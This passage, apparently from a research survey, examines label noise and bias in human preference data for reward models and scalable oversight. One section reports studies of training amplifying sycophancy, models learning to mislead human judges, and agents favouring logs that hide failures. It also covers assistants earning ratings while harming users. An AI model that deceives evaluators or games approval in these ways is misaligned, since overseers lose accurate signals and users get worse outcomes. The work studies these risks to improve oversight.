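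In their model, each example is a point in the space of a language model's internal features. The points form two clusters, and the right answer is, say, "yes" throughout one cluster and "no" throughout the other. After a limited amount of training on uniformly flipped labels, the chance of a mistake on a new example stays close to zero, provided that the flip rate e is far enough below one half. The required distance shrinks as labels accumulate. The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as

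1 / (γ²(1 − 2e)²),

where γ measures how tightly packed the clusters are. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² is the same one that appears in the clustering bounds.

Im and Li tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using statements that reveal whether a model has a certain disposition. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels on statements about trading with agents it cannot interact with than on statements about removing safety precautions. This fits the theory, because the two clusters were 18.3 units apart for the trading statements and 5.1 units apart for the safety statements.

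The guarantee also covers one kind of patterned error. If people are more likely to pick the worse reply when the two are close in quality, the flip rate differs between pairs but never exceeds one half. The majority then still picks the better reply in every pair, as with uniform flips.

Im and Li expect the result to hold even if every label has its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing e. Their argument limits how many labels are wrong, but not where they fall. That may be enough for two tight clusters, but real data can contain a recognisable group, such as the medical questions, in which most labels are wrong even though the average rate seems safe, as the patterned dataset's 10% does.

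People often describe the noise in real datasets by a single rate. Im and Li, for example, cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used preference dataset, are noise. But a reward model could perform well with 25% of its labels flipped at random and badly with only 10% flipped, if those were concentrated in one part of the data.

### When people favour long answers

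A bias towards some feature of the replies, such as length, is a common way for errors to concentrate. Let d be reply A's true lead over B, and let b be the advantage that A gains from being longer. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)).

Suppose A is half a point worse than B, so d is −0.5, but length gives A a one-point advantage. The sum is +0.5, so A wins 62% of comparisons instead of the 38% it would win without the bias.

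The overall accuracy of the labels can hide this. Suppose the longer reply is half a point better in half of the pairs and half a point worse in the others. The bias raises the better reply's win rate to 82% when that reply is longer and lowers it to 38% when that reply is shorter. Overall, the better reply wins 60% of comparisons, compared with 62% if nobody cared about length. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but most annotators prefer the worse reply in half of the pairs.

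A reward model trained on these labels learns a score equal to

true quality + (bias per unit of length × length).

These scores fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Uniform flips produce log-odds that don't add up across three replies, which an analyst can notice. A length bias doesn't cause this mismatch, so a good fit is no evidence that the scores measure quality. To detect the bias, researchers need outside information, such as comparisons between replies that differ only in length.

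A bias towards whichever reply appears first is much easier to handle than a bias towards length because, as in the indecision example, showing the replies in random order keeps the better one ahead. Random ordering can't remove a length bias, since length is part of the reply itself. A bias does the most damage when most raters share it, because opposite biases can offset each other. If half of the raters favoured long replies by one point and the other half favoured short ones by one point, the worse reply would win 62% of comparisons with the first half and 18% with the second, or 40% overall.

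Ratings of harmful requests show what a shared effect looks like in human data. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for pairs of requests that in their view asked for the same thing in different words:

| Pair of requests | People | Differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
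|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |

In both cases, more than a fifth of the raters gave very different scores to the two wordings. These differences cancelled out for the app but mostly ran in one direction for the reactor, so a program trained on the average ratings would learn to score one reactor wording about 15 points lower than the other.

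The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, however. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably take the first as sabotage and the second as recklessness. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model rewrite each original request at eleven levels of harm and kept up to two versions of each. Some similar pairs may therefore be versions of one original that were meant to differ in harm.

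### Simulated mistakes with simulated robots

Real labels seldom come with a record of which ones are wrong, so researchers also study patterned errors by creating them. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. A program with access to the true reward labelled the clips, and the researchers then made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong. They used three walking or running tasks (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks.

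Their errors followed several patterns:

- **Similar clips:** the labels are wrong for the pairs that most resemble each other, either in the raw data or in a compressed version produced by a neural network.
- **Unsure pairs:** the labels are wrong where the reward model, at that stage of training, predicts nearly equal rewards.
- **Large movements:** the labels are more likely to be wrong for pairs that differ in a chosen feature, such as how much force the robot applies at its joints.
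- **Combinations:** a weighted score picks out pairs that are, for example, both similar and unsure.
- **Adversarial errors:** the labels are wrong where the reward model already finds the wrong answer most plausible, which makes the mistakes hard to detect.

Several of these patterns are more extreme than the patterned dataset. With unsure pairs, for instance, every label in the affected group is wrong.

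The main learning method was RIME, which tries to remove errors as it learns. It trusts labels that agree with its reward model's predictions, and discards or reverses labels that disagree strongly. The table shows the average final return over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Errors | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
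| HalfCheetah | Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| HalfCheetah | Unsure pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | Similar and unsure | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Walker | Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | Unsure pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Walker | Similar and unsure | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |
| Quadruped | Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
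| Quadruped | Similar clips | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| Quadruped | Unsure pairs | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| Quadruped | Similar and unsure | 326 | 231 | 156 | 91 |

On HalfCheetah, RIME still learned a fair amount with 40% uniform errors, but it learned nothing when the same number of errors fell on pairs for which the reward model had no firm prediction. This may be because RIME detects errors by how strongly a label disagrees with the reward model's prediction, and a wrong label can't disagree strongly with a weak prediction. If RIME accepts enough wrong labels of one kind, the reward model learns the wrong order, and correct labels start to look like errors.

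Patterned errors led to lower returns than uniform ones in 65 of the 96 comparisons on the walking and running tasks, and in 49 of 60 on the robot-arm tasks. The results varied greatly by task, with patterned errors worse in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. Many of the differences are also small for averages of five runs. With 10% errors on HalfCheetah, for example, the gap between 652 and 550 could easily be due to chance, because individual runs with unsure pairs varied so much. The collapse at 40% errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

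### When patterned errors were easier

With an error rate of 40% on Walker, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were uniform. Similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so ranking two of them in the wrong order does little harm to the reward model. Uniform errors are just as likely when one clip shows a robot falling over and the other shows it walking.

This advantage depends on how one measures similarity. When Li, Kethireddy and Das used the compressed data instead, RIME's score on Walker at 40% fell to 94. They suggest that clips can be close together in the compressed data even when their rewards differ.

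Errors tied to large movements were also easier than uniform ones at every error rate on Walker, and in 8 of the 12 settings with the robot arm. In a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, the return at a 30% error rate was 3,897 with these errors and 1,718 with uniform ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that RIME can learn the rule behind the errors, and does so more easily as errors become more common, but they didn't test this directly. On HalfCheetah the same type of error was harder than uniform error at 30% and 40%, so RIME won't necessarily find a rule just because it is simple.

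The combined errors look especially difficult partly because of how the researchers chose them. They tried several weightings of large movements and unsure pairs at each error rate and reported the "optimum" one, while the uniform errors had no setting to adjust.

### When removing errors backfired

Li, Kethireddy and Das also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods with no special handling of wrong labels. By the published averages, at least one of them beat RIME in 26 of 32 settings on HalfCheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped. The paper's text gives larger shares of 94%, 63% and 56%.

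These counts make RIME look worse than it was, because if all four methods were equally good, one of the other three would still beat RIME in 24 of 32 settings by chance. A comparison with PEBBLE alone is fairer. PEBBLE beat RIME in 30 of the 84 settings with patterned errors and in 4 of the 12 with uniform errors, which are almost the same proportions. Across the three tasks, RIME kept its advantage over PEBBLE when the errors were patterned.

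HalfCheetah is the exception. PEBBLE won 18 of the 28 patterned settings there, some by a wide margin, but only one of the four uniform ones. With 40% errors on pairs that were both similar and unsure, PEBBLE scored 280 and RIME scored 0. With 40% errors on unsure pairs, all three simpler methods scored between 171 and 211, and RIME scored 2. Removing suspicious labels can therefore do more harm than leaving them in, but this experiment gives no reliable way to predict when it will.

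SURF often did worst of the four on HalfCheetah. It uses its own reward model to label additional pairs, which may multiply the mistakes the model has already learned.

Li, Kethireddy and Das generated all of these errors with a program and leave studies with people to future work. Their results show how much damage a given pattern can do, but not how often people's mistakes follow it.

### Language models as labellers

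In a smaller test, the errors were not scripted. Three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that can interpret images, compared pictures from two tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving a football into a goal with a robot arm. For comparison, the researchers trained on labels with the same share of uniform errors:

| Task | Model size | Labels wrong | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform errors |
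|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On the pole task, almost half of the smallest model's labels were wrong, but the program still learned to balance the pole reasonably well, while the same share of uniform errors led to complete failure. Li, Kethireddy and Das found that most of the model's mistakes involved pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. In the football task, it also missed details, such as a ball already in the goal.

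The researchers conclude that language models' mistakes resemble errors on similar clips, and the examples support this. But the returns do not show that such mistakes are generally less harmful, since uniform errors gave the higher return in four of the six rows. The differences may mean little, because they ran the two larger models only once each and no version solved the football task.

### Do inconsistent people pull the labels one way?

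Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in human ratings also has a direction. They studied the PluriHarms ratings and PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. In both, they looked for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart.

In PluriHarms, this happened in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But the researchers thought that one request was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs they examined. In at least 106 of the 240 cases, the person had rated that request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought right. A stricter count, with only differences of more than 30 points on equivalent requests and clear reversals on the others, gives 78 cases (12%).

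The PRISM figure is also uncertain, but because two analyses using the same similarity threshold give conflicting rates. The main analysis reports inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs (20%), while a robustness check reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%).

To find the direction of the inconsistency, the researchers also sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as they did in general, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

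People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The half with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Such a gap would be unlikely if inconsistent people only added random error.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. That figure appears to be the sum of two results. Using only the consistent annotators' ratings changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent annotators' ratings changed it for 11 (7.3%). If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict for closer to 11% of requests. They also describe the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

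Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, with 64% written at the three middle levels of harm. A small shift in the average can easily change the verdict on such requests.

### Inconsistency or a different threshold?

More importantly, the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. Requests within one theme can differ greatly in harm, so someone who rates them differently may be judging well. Li, Mire and colleagues wrote their requests to differ in harm, and the average human ratings followed the intended harm levels with a rank correlation of 0.59.

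The way people use the scale could also produce the link with lower ratings. Suppose one theme contains five requests with harm levels from 4 to 8, and another contains five with levels from 0 to 4. Two people use only the ends of the scale and never waver:

| Gives 100 to | Average rating | Ratio, more harmful theme | Ratio, less harmful theme | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 and above | 60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
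| Level 7 and above | 20 | 1.69 | 0 | 0.84 |

The lenient person appears more than twice as inconsistent, although the two differ only in their criterion for "harmful" and would both repeat every answer if asked again. The stricter person could have the higher ratio with another mix of requests, so this example does not prove that the reported correlation is an artefact, but it shows that the correlation could arise even if every answer were stable.

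Ghafouri and colleagues answer a related objection, that the inconsistent people were just inattentive. They point out that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that wording and content affected how often they occurred. These are reasonable replies, but a fixed difference in thresholds would also produce inconsistencies among people who passed the checks.

They also found that people's backgrounds explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. This doesn't settle the matter either, since background predicts harm ratings only weakly too. Li, Mire and colleagues found that people's traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, while the requests' features explained 27%.

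If the people with high ratios answer without much thought, removing them improves the labels. If they are consistently more permissive, removing them replaces one group's standards with another's, and a reward model trained on the remaining labels will be stricter than the public it is meant to represent. Showing everyone the same requests again a few weeks later would help to tell which is true, because lenient people would give roughly the same ratings and people answering without much thought would not.

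The stronger evidence for unstable answers is therefore direct, as when a rater gives very different scores to an identical exchange or rates the plainly more harmful of two requests as less harmful. One rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

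### Dropping or forcing ties

Many projects discard ties before training. Li, Kethireddy and Das do so because they say ties make no difference, but ties do matter under the training rule they describe. A tie counts as half a win for each item, which pulls the two scores together. If the model has one item two points ahead, a tie pulls on that gap with a weight of 0.38, compared with only 0.12 for a label that agrees with the model.

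How much dropping ties distorts the scores depends on why people call them. The next table applies Rao and Kupper's model, in which people miss small differences, and Davidson's, in which calling a tie is a separate step. Reply A truly leads by two points, and equally good replies would tie half of the time. The figures are the leads that a standard Bradley–Terry fit would give A:

| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
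|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Half a win each | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Forced, with 80% going to B | 1.2 | 0.5 |

As noted earlier, dropping ties exaggerates the lead only under Rao and Kupper's model, while counting them as half-wins understates it under both models. Choosing the right way to handle ties requires some idea of how people decide that two replies are equal.

The last row shows what could happen if B were the longer reply and raters had to pick a winner, usually choosing the longer reply when unsure. If half of the raters would have called a tie, and 80% of those pick B, it wins 65% of comparisons and gains a lead of 0.6 points, even where the replies are equally good. The raters who saw a real difference had no bias towards length, so the whole lead comes from those who saw none. A forced choice can also recover some information if raters who are forced to choose have a slight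 but real leaning, as the kidney study suggested.

Dropping ties also leaves easy and objective requests underrepresented, because ties are more common there, and this can affect the fitted scores.

Ties can also show that a feature matters little. Suppose 100 people compare two equally accurate replies of different lengths, and 90 call a tie, eight prefer the long reply and two prefer the short one. If the ties are dropped, the long reply wins 80% of the comparisons and leads by 1.4 points. If each tie counts as half a win for each reply, the long reply wins 53% and leads by 0.1. A reward model trained without the ties would treat length as important, although 90% of the people had no preference.

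Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" and recording how often they do, since a high rate may mean that the item is ambiguous or the instructions are unclear. For greetings and similar exchanges, they suggest asking only whether a reply is acceptable. Separate options for "equally good" and "cannot judge" would preserve more information than a single tie button, because only "equally good" is a reason to bring the two scores closer together.

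## When training seeks out the judge's mistakes

Training a model on human judgements makes highly rated outputs more common, including the ones that judges rate highly by mistake. If developers measure how often judges are wrong about the model's outputs before this training, their estimate can be far too low for the trained model.

### Choosing the best of many

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 28% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but so convincing that judges rate them above the right ones. For each question, the model produces several candidates, and a program keeps the highest-rated one.

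For comparison, suppose judges make uniform mistakes instead. Every candidate, right or wrong, has the same 2% chance of an undeserved top rating, and judges otherwise rate right answers above wrong ones. The table shows how often the program keeps a wrong answer:

| Candidates per question | Convincing wrong answers | Uniform mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 3% |
| 16 | 28% | 8% |
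| 64 | 73% | 22% |

A little selection helps in both cases because it removes plainly wrong answers. With more candidates, one is likely to be a convincing wrong answer, which then wins. Uniform mistakes also determine the winner more often as candidates are added, but most of them are made on right answers, so the share of wrong answers never exceeds the original 30%.

The result depends on judges preferring convincing wrong answers to right ones. If they rated the two equally, selection would raise the share of convincing wrong answers only from 2% to 2.8%. But almost all the wrong answers selected would be convincing, so judges would accept nearly all of them, compared with one wrong answer in 15 before selection.

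Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule. Let g be 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let U be the share of candidates that score no higher than a given output. Choosing the best of N changes the share of outputs with the trait by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have high scores. For the convincing answers and 64 candidates, this gives a rise of 71 percentage points, from 2% to 73%. If scores are unrelated to the trait, the covariance is zero and the share stays the same.

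Training follows a similar rule, with U^(N−1) replaced by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is the strength of the training. Only the average scores matter when training is weak, but the highest scores dominate when it is strong, which can reverse the result. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and their scores average half a point lower than those of right answers but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, training with β = 0.5 reduces the share of wrong answers to 9%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 33%. A short trial run could therefore show fewer wrong answers even when further training would produce more of them.

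Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They point out that optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the scores, and that this bias has to come from the judgements, as the preference for long replies does. The effect is small if the original model is hardly ever sycophantic.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some mistakes arise because judges lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models judges who see only observations, such as a log file, and form a belief about what the AI system did. They choose between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the value they expect under that belief. Anyone with the same observations and belief would make the same mistakes, even though these judges are no more careless than judges who see everything.

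Training on such judgements maximises how good the behaviour looks. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which judges rate outcomes too high or too low. Lang and colleagues use these terms to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** overestimation is higher, and so is apparent value.
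- **Overjustification:** underestimation is lower, but so is true value.

They prove that at least one of these failures occurs if training settles on behaviour that is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best to the judges. The selected behaviour then has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best behaviour, so by the equation it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

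In their examples, an assistant installs software and the judge reads the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation deserves a rating of −5 and a skipped one 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it failed and a four-in-five chance that it was skipped, and so rates it −1. A failure that leaves no message is therefore rated four points too high, so training favours logs without error messages.

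A suspicious judge creates the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation with an empty log is worth 6, and one with a detailed log proving the success is worth 5, because the judge has to read the log. A skipped installation also leaves an empty log and is worth 0. A judge who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped installation rates it 3 and the detailed log 5. Training then produces detailed logs, although a success with an empty log is worth more.

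If judges knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would be right on average and neither failure would occur. Real judges have to guess how the system behaves, and training can change that behaviour after they have formed their expectations.

Knowing what judges believe can help. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues gave the learning program a correct model of the judge's beliefs, and it found the best behaviour in three, while standard training found it in none. In the fourth case, different values would have produced the same feedback, so no amount of data could have shown which values were right. This was also true of one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck.

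Writing down a person's beliefs about everything a system might have done is unrealistic, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs as a list of features, each with a strength. Its example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. A program that modelled this belief could count their approval in favour of grasping instead of hovering.

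This works only if people's beliefs vary enough. If judges believe that every successful grasp was also gentle, their approval shows only the combined value of grasping and gentleness. Videos in which they see a rough grasp would separate the two values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when, in effect, no such ambiguity remains about any behaviour that can occur.

Nobody has an exact list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace an exact model of those features if the broader one is complete and can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it with human judges.

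### An experiment from 2024 and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's errors in judging two models' output before and after the models were trained. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program.

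The researchers used two reward models for the passages. The first learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The figures show people's errors before and after training:

| Task | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
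|---|---|---|
| Passages, first reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, second reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward model, people did worse than chance by the end. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become less careful.

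When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests that the original reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

However, the setup gave the models little chance to learn the right answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained saw only a short opening extract, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of cases. When the three researchers provided the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

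They tried this with only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human evaluations. The missing text also cannot be the whole explanation, because when they removed it again while keeping the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Some of the original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check them. On this reading, the experiment is a case of partial observation. It is good evidence that people approve more wrong answers after a model has trained with a reward model that lacks the information to check them, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has that information. The critics accept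 that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Judges may also lack information because they give their rating too early. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant trained on immediate satisfaction received steadily better ratings while its customers' outcomes got worse. By the end, customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. Collecting the ratings after a simulated purchase largely fixed this. A language model played the customers during training, but a later study with real people also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction with the assistant trained on the later ratings.

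*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar combination in a marketplace test. After training, more than 80% of replies received the top rating, a 48% increase, and empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

### Does assistance make judges more accurate?

An AI assistant might help judges who err because a task is too hard for them, but the results are mixed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and told them that the AI system was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people questioned a chatbot, and their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The chatbot alone was 75% accurate, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

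Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the chatbot had got wrong. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, and each person saw only one such question.

In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after seeing an AI answer. Those who also received AI-written suggestions for what to check got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

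Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results by using people's verdicts only where an AI fact-checker was least confident. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

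Showing people the evidence the fact-checker found raised it further, to 91.3%. The fact-checker's verdicts were less useful. When people saw a verdict with its reasoning, they did better if the verdict was right but worse if it was wrong. The evidence alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

The evidence no longer made a detectable difference when the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Showing people the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

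Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. A single adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges in a weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

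The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve. Based on the reported percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, so random variation could explain the difference between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than the comparison with the single adviser.

None of these studies trained a model on the assisted judgements, so they measure errors before training has selected for them. A method that halves mistakes might still leave a few that training would amplify. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that did train models through debate. In one, models exploited the reward less than under standard training on AI feedback. In the other, debaters also learned to exploit the judge, which was a weaker AI model.

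### What happens after "unsure"

An "unsure" option could stop judges from approving outputs they don't understand, but its effect depends on what happens to those outputs. In an invented example, an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong:

| Output | Approved | Rejected | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Good | 810 | 18 | 72 |

Wrong outputs make up 36% of the "unsure" cases but only 10% of the total, so these cases are worth a closer look. Suppose a second reviewer with more time would judge 90% of them correctly. The possible defaults then compare as follows:

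| "Unsure" cases are | Wrong outputs that pass | Good outputs stopped | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| Stopped | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Reviewed | 24 | 25 | 112 |

If outputs pass when the overseer is unsure, three times as many wrong ones get through as when unsure cases are stopped. If training also rewards unsure cases as though they were approved, a wrong output that nobody can assess gets the same reward as a good one. Stopping unsure cases removes the incentive to produce such outputs, but penalises good outputs that are hard to check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the passage model rewarded only for being right gave unconvincing explanations, and people often answered "unsure", which counted as not approving.

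Payment can also discourage people from admitting doubt. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid $2 for "unsure", $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, and $2 for a wrong one, so a hesitant guess never paid less than "unsure". They wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, which makes sense when measuring accuracy but would be a poor rule for an overseer whose doubts should trigger a review. Jain and colleagues likewise asked people to avoid "Can't confidently assess" and scored it as incorrect.

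In the study, the AI fact-checker sent people only the sentences it was less sure about. This caught many errors, but the fact-checker's accuracy figures imply that about 125 of its 236 mistakes were on sentences it was more confident about, which people never got the chance to correct.

Human doubt has the same weakness, and training can make it worse. After the model was trained, the people who judged the passages were more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right. Suppose the overseer in the example now approves 60 of the 100 wrong outputs, rejects 30 and is unsure about 10. Even with a second review of every unsure case, 61 would pass instead of 24. There would also be fewer unsure cases, which could look like progress to anyone who monitored only the overseer's workload.

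## Estimating the error pattern and correcting for it

### Different weights for different answers

The simplest correction replaces a single assumed error rate with the rates at which people actually give each answer. On a logarithmic scale, DCRC, the clustering method from the bird-song study, gives every answer the same weight, ln α, which is 2.43 at e = 0.15. A corrected version would score each group k by

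log p(k) + the sum of log C(t, a) over the triplets that include the item.

Here a is the recorded answer, t is the answer that would be correct if the item were in group k, and C(t, a) is how often people answer a when t is correct. If the groups of the other two items are uncertain, the program averages over the possible values of t.

The new weights are the logarithms of the ratios given earlier for the bird-song participants. A "yes" has a weight of 3.91 against a true "no" and 3.15 against a true "don't know". A "don't know" has a weight of only 1.52 against a true "yes".

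The difference matters most when answers conflict. Suppose a clip appears in two triplets, and the correct answer to both is "yes" if the clip belongs to group A and "don't know" if it belongs to group C. A participant answers "yes" to one and "don't know" to the other. Equal weights would make the two answers cancel out, but with the estimated weights, the "yes" outweighs the "don't know" by 3.15 − 1.52 = 1.63. If A and C were equally likely before these answers, A is now about five times as likely as C.

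### Counting errors on known answers

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to ask questions whose answers the researchers already know, as in the bird-song study, but rare errors are hard to measure this way. The participants said "yes" to only 2 of the 128 triplets whose true answer was "no". If the answers were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%, and the weight, estimated at 3.91, could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.0. Even 2.7 is above 2.43, so the data support a larger weight for "yes" but don't determine how much larger.

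Separate tables for each person are even harder to estimate. At least four of the six participants never made this mistake, so their estimated rate would be zero, and a single "yes" from any one of them would rule out "no". Statisticians usually prevent this by adding a small imaginary count to every cell. Adding one answer to each cell of the pooled table lowers the weight from 3.91 to 3.52.

Common errors are easier to measure but still take many questions. To estimate a 20% abstention rate to within five percentage points, researchers need about 250 triplets whose true answer is "yes". Only about one in six random bird-song triplets had that answer, so a random sample would need nearly 1,600 triplets. Researchers could pick suitable triplets instead, but people may change their criterion when the mix of questions changes, as some of the face-matching studies found. The measured rates then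 might not apply to the real task.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

If several people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate error rates without knowing any true answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each annotator a separate confusion matrix and assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, annotators err independently of one another. The method has four steps:

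1. For each question, start with the share of votes for each answer as the probability that it is true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each true answer is and to fill in each annotator's matrix. A question that is 70% likely to be a "same" pair counts as 0.7 of a "same" pair and 0.3 of a "different" pair.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each question. Multiply the overall frequency of each true answer by the chance that every annotator would respond as they did, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
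4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

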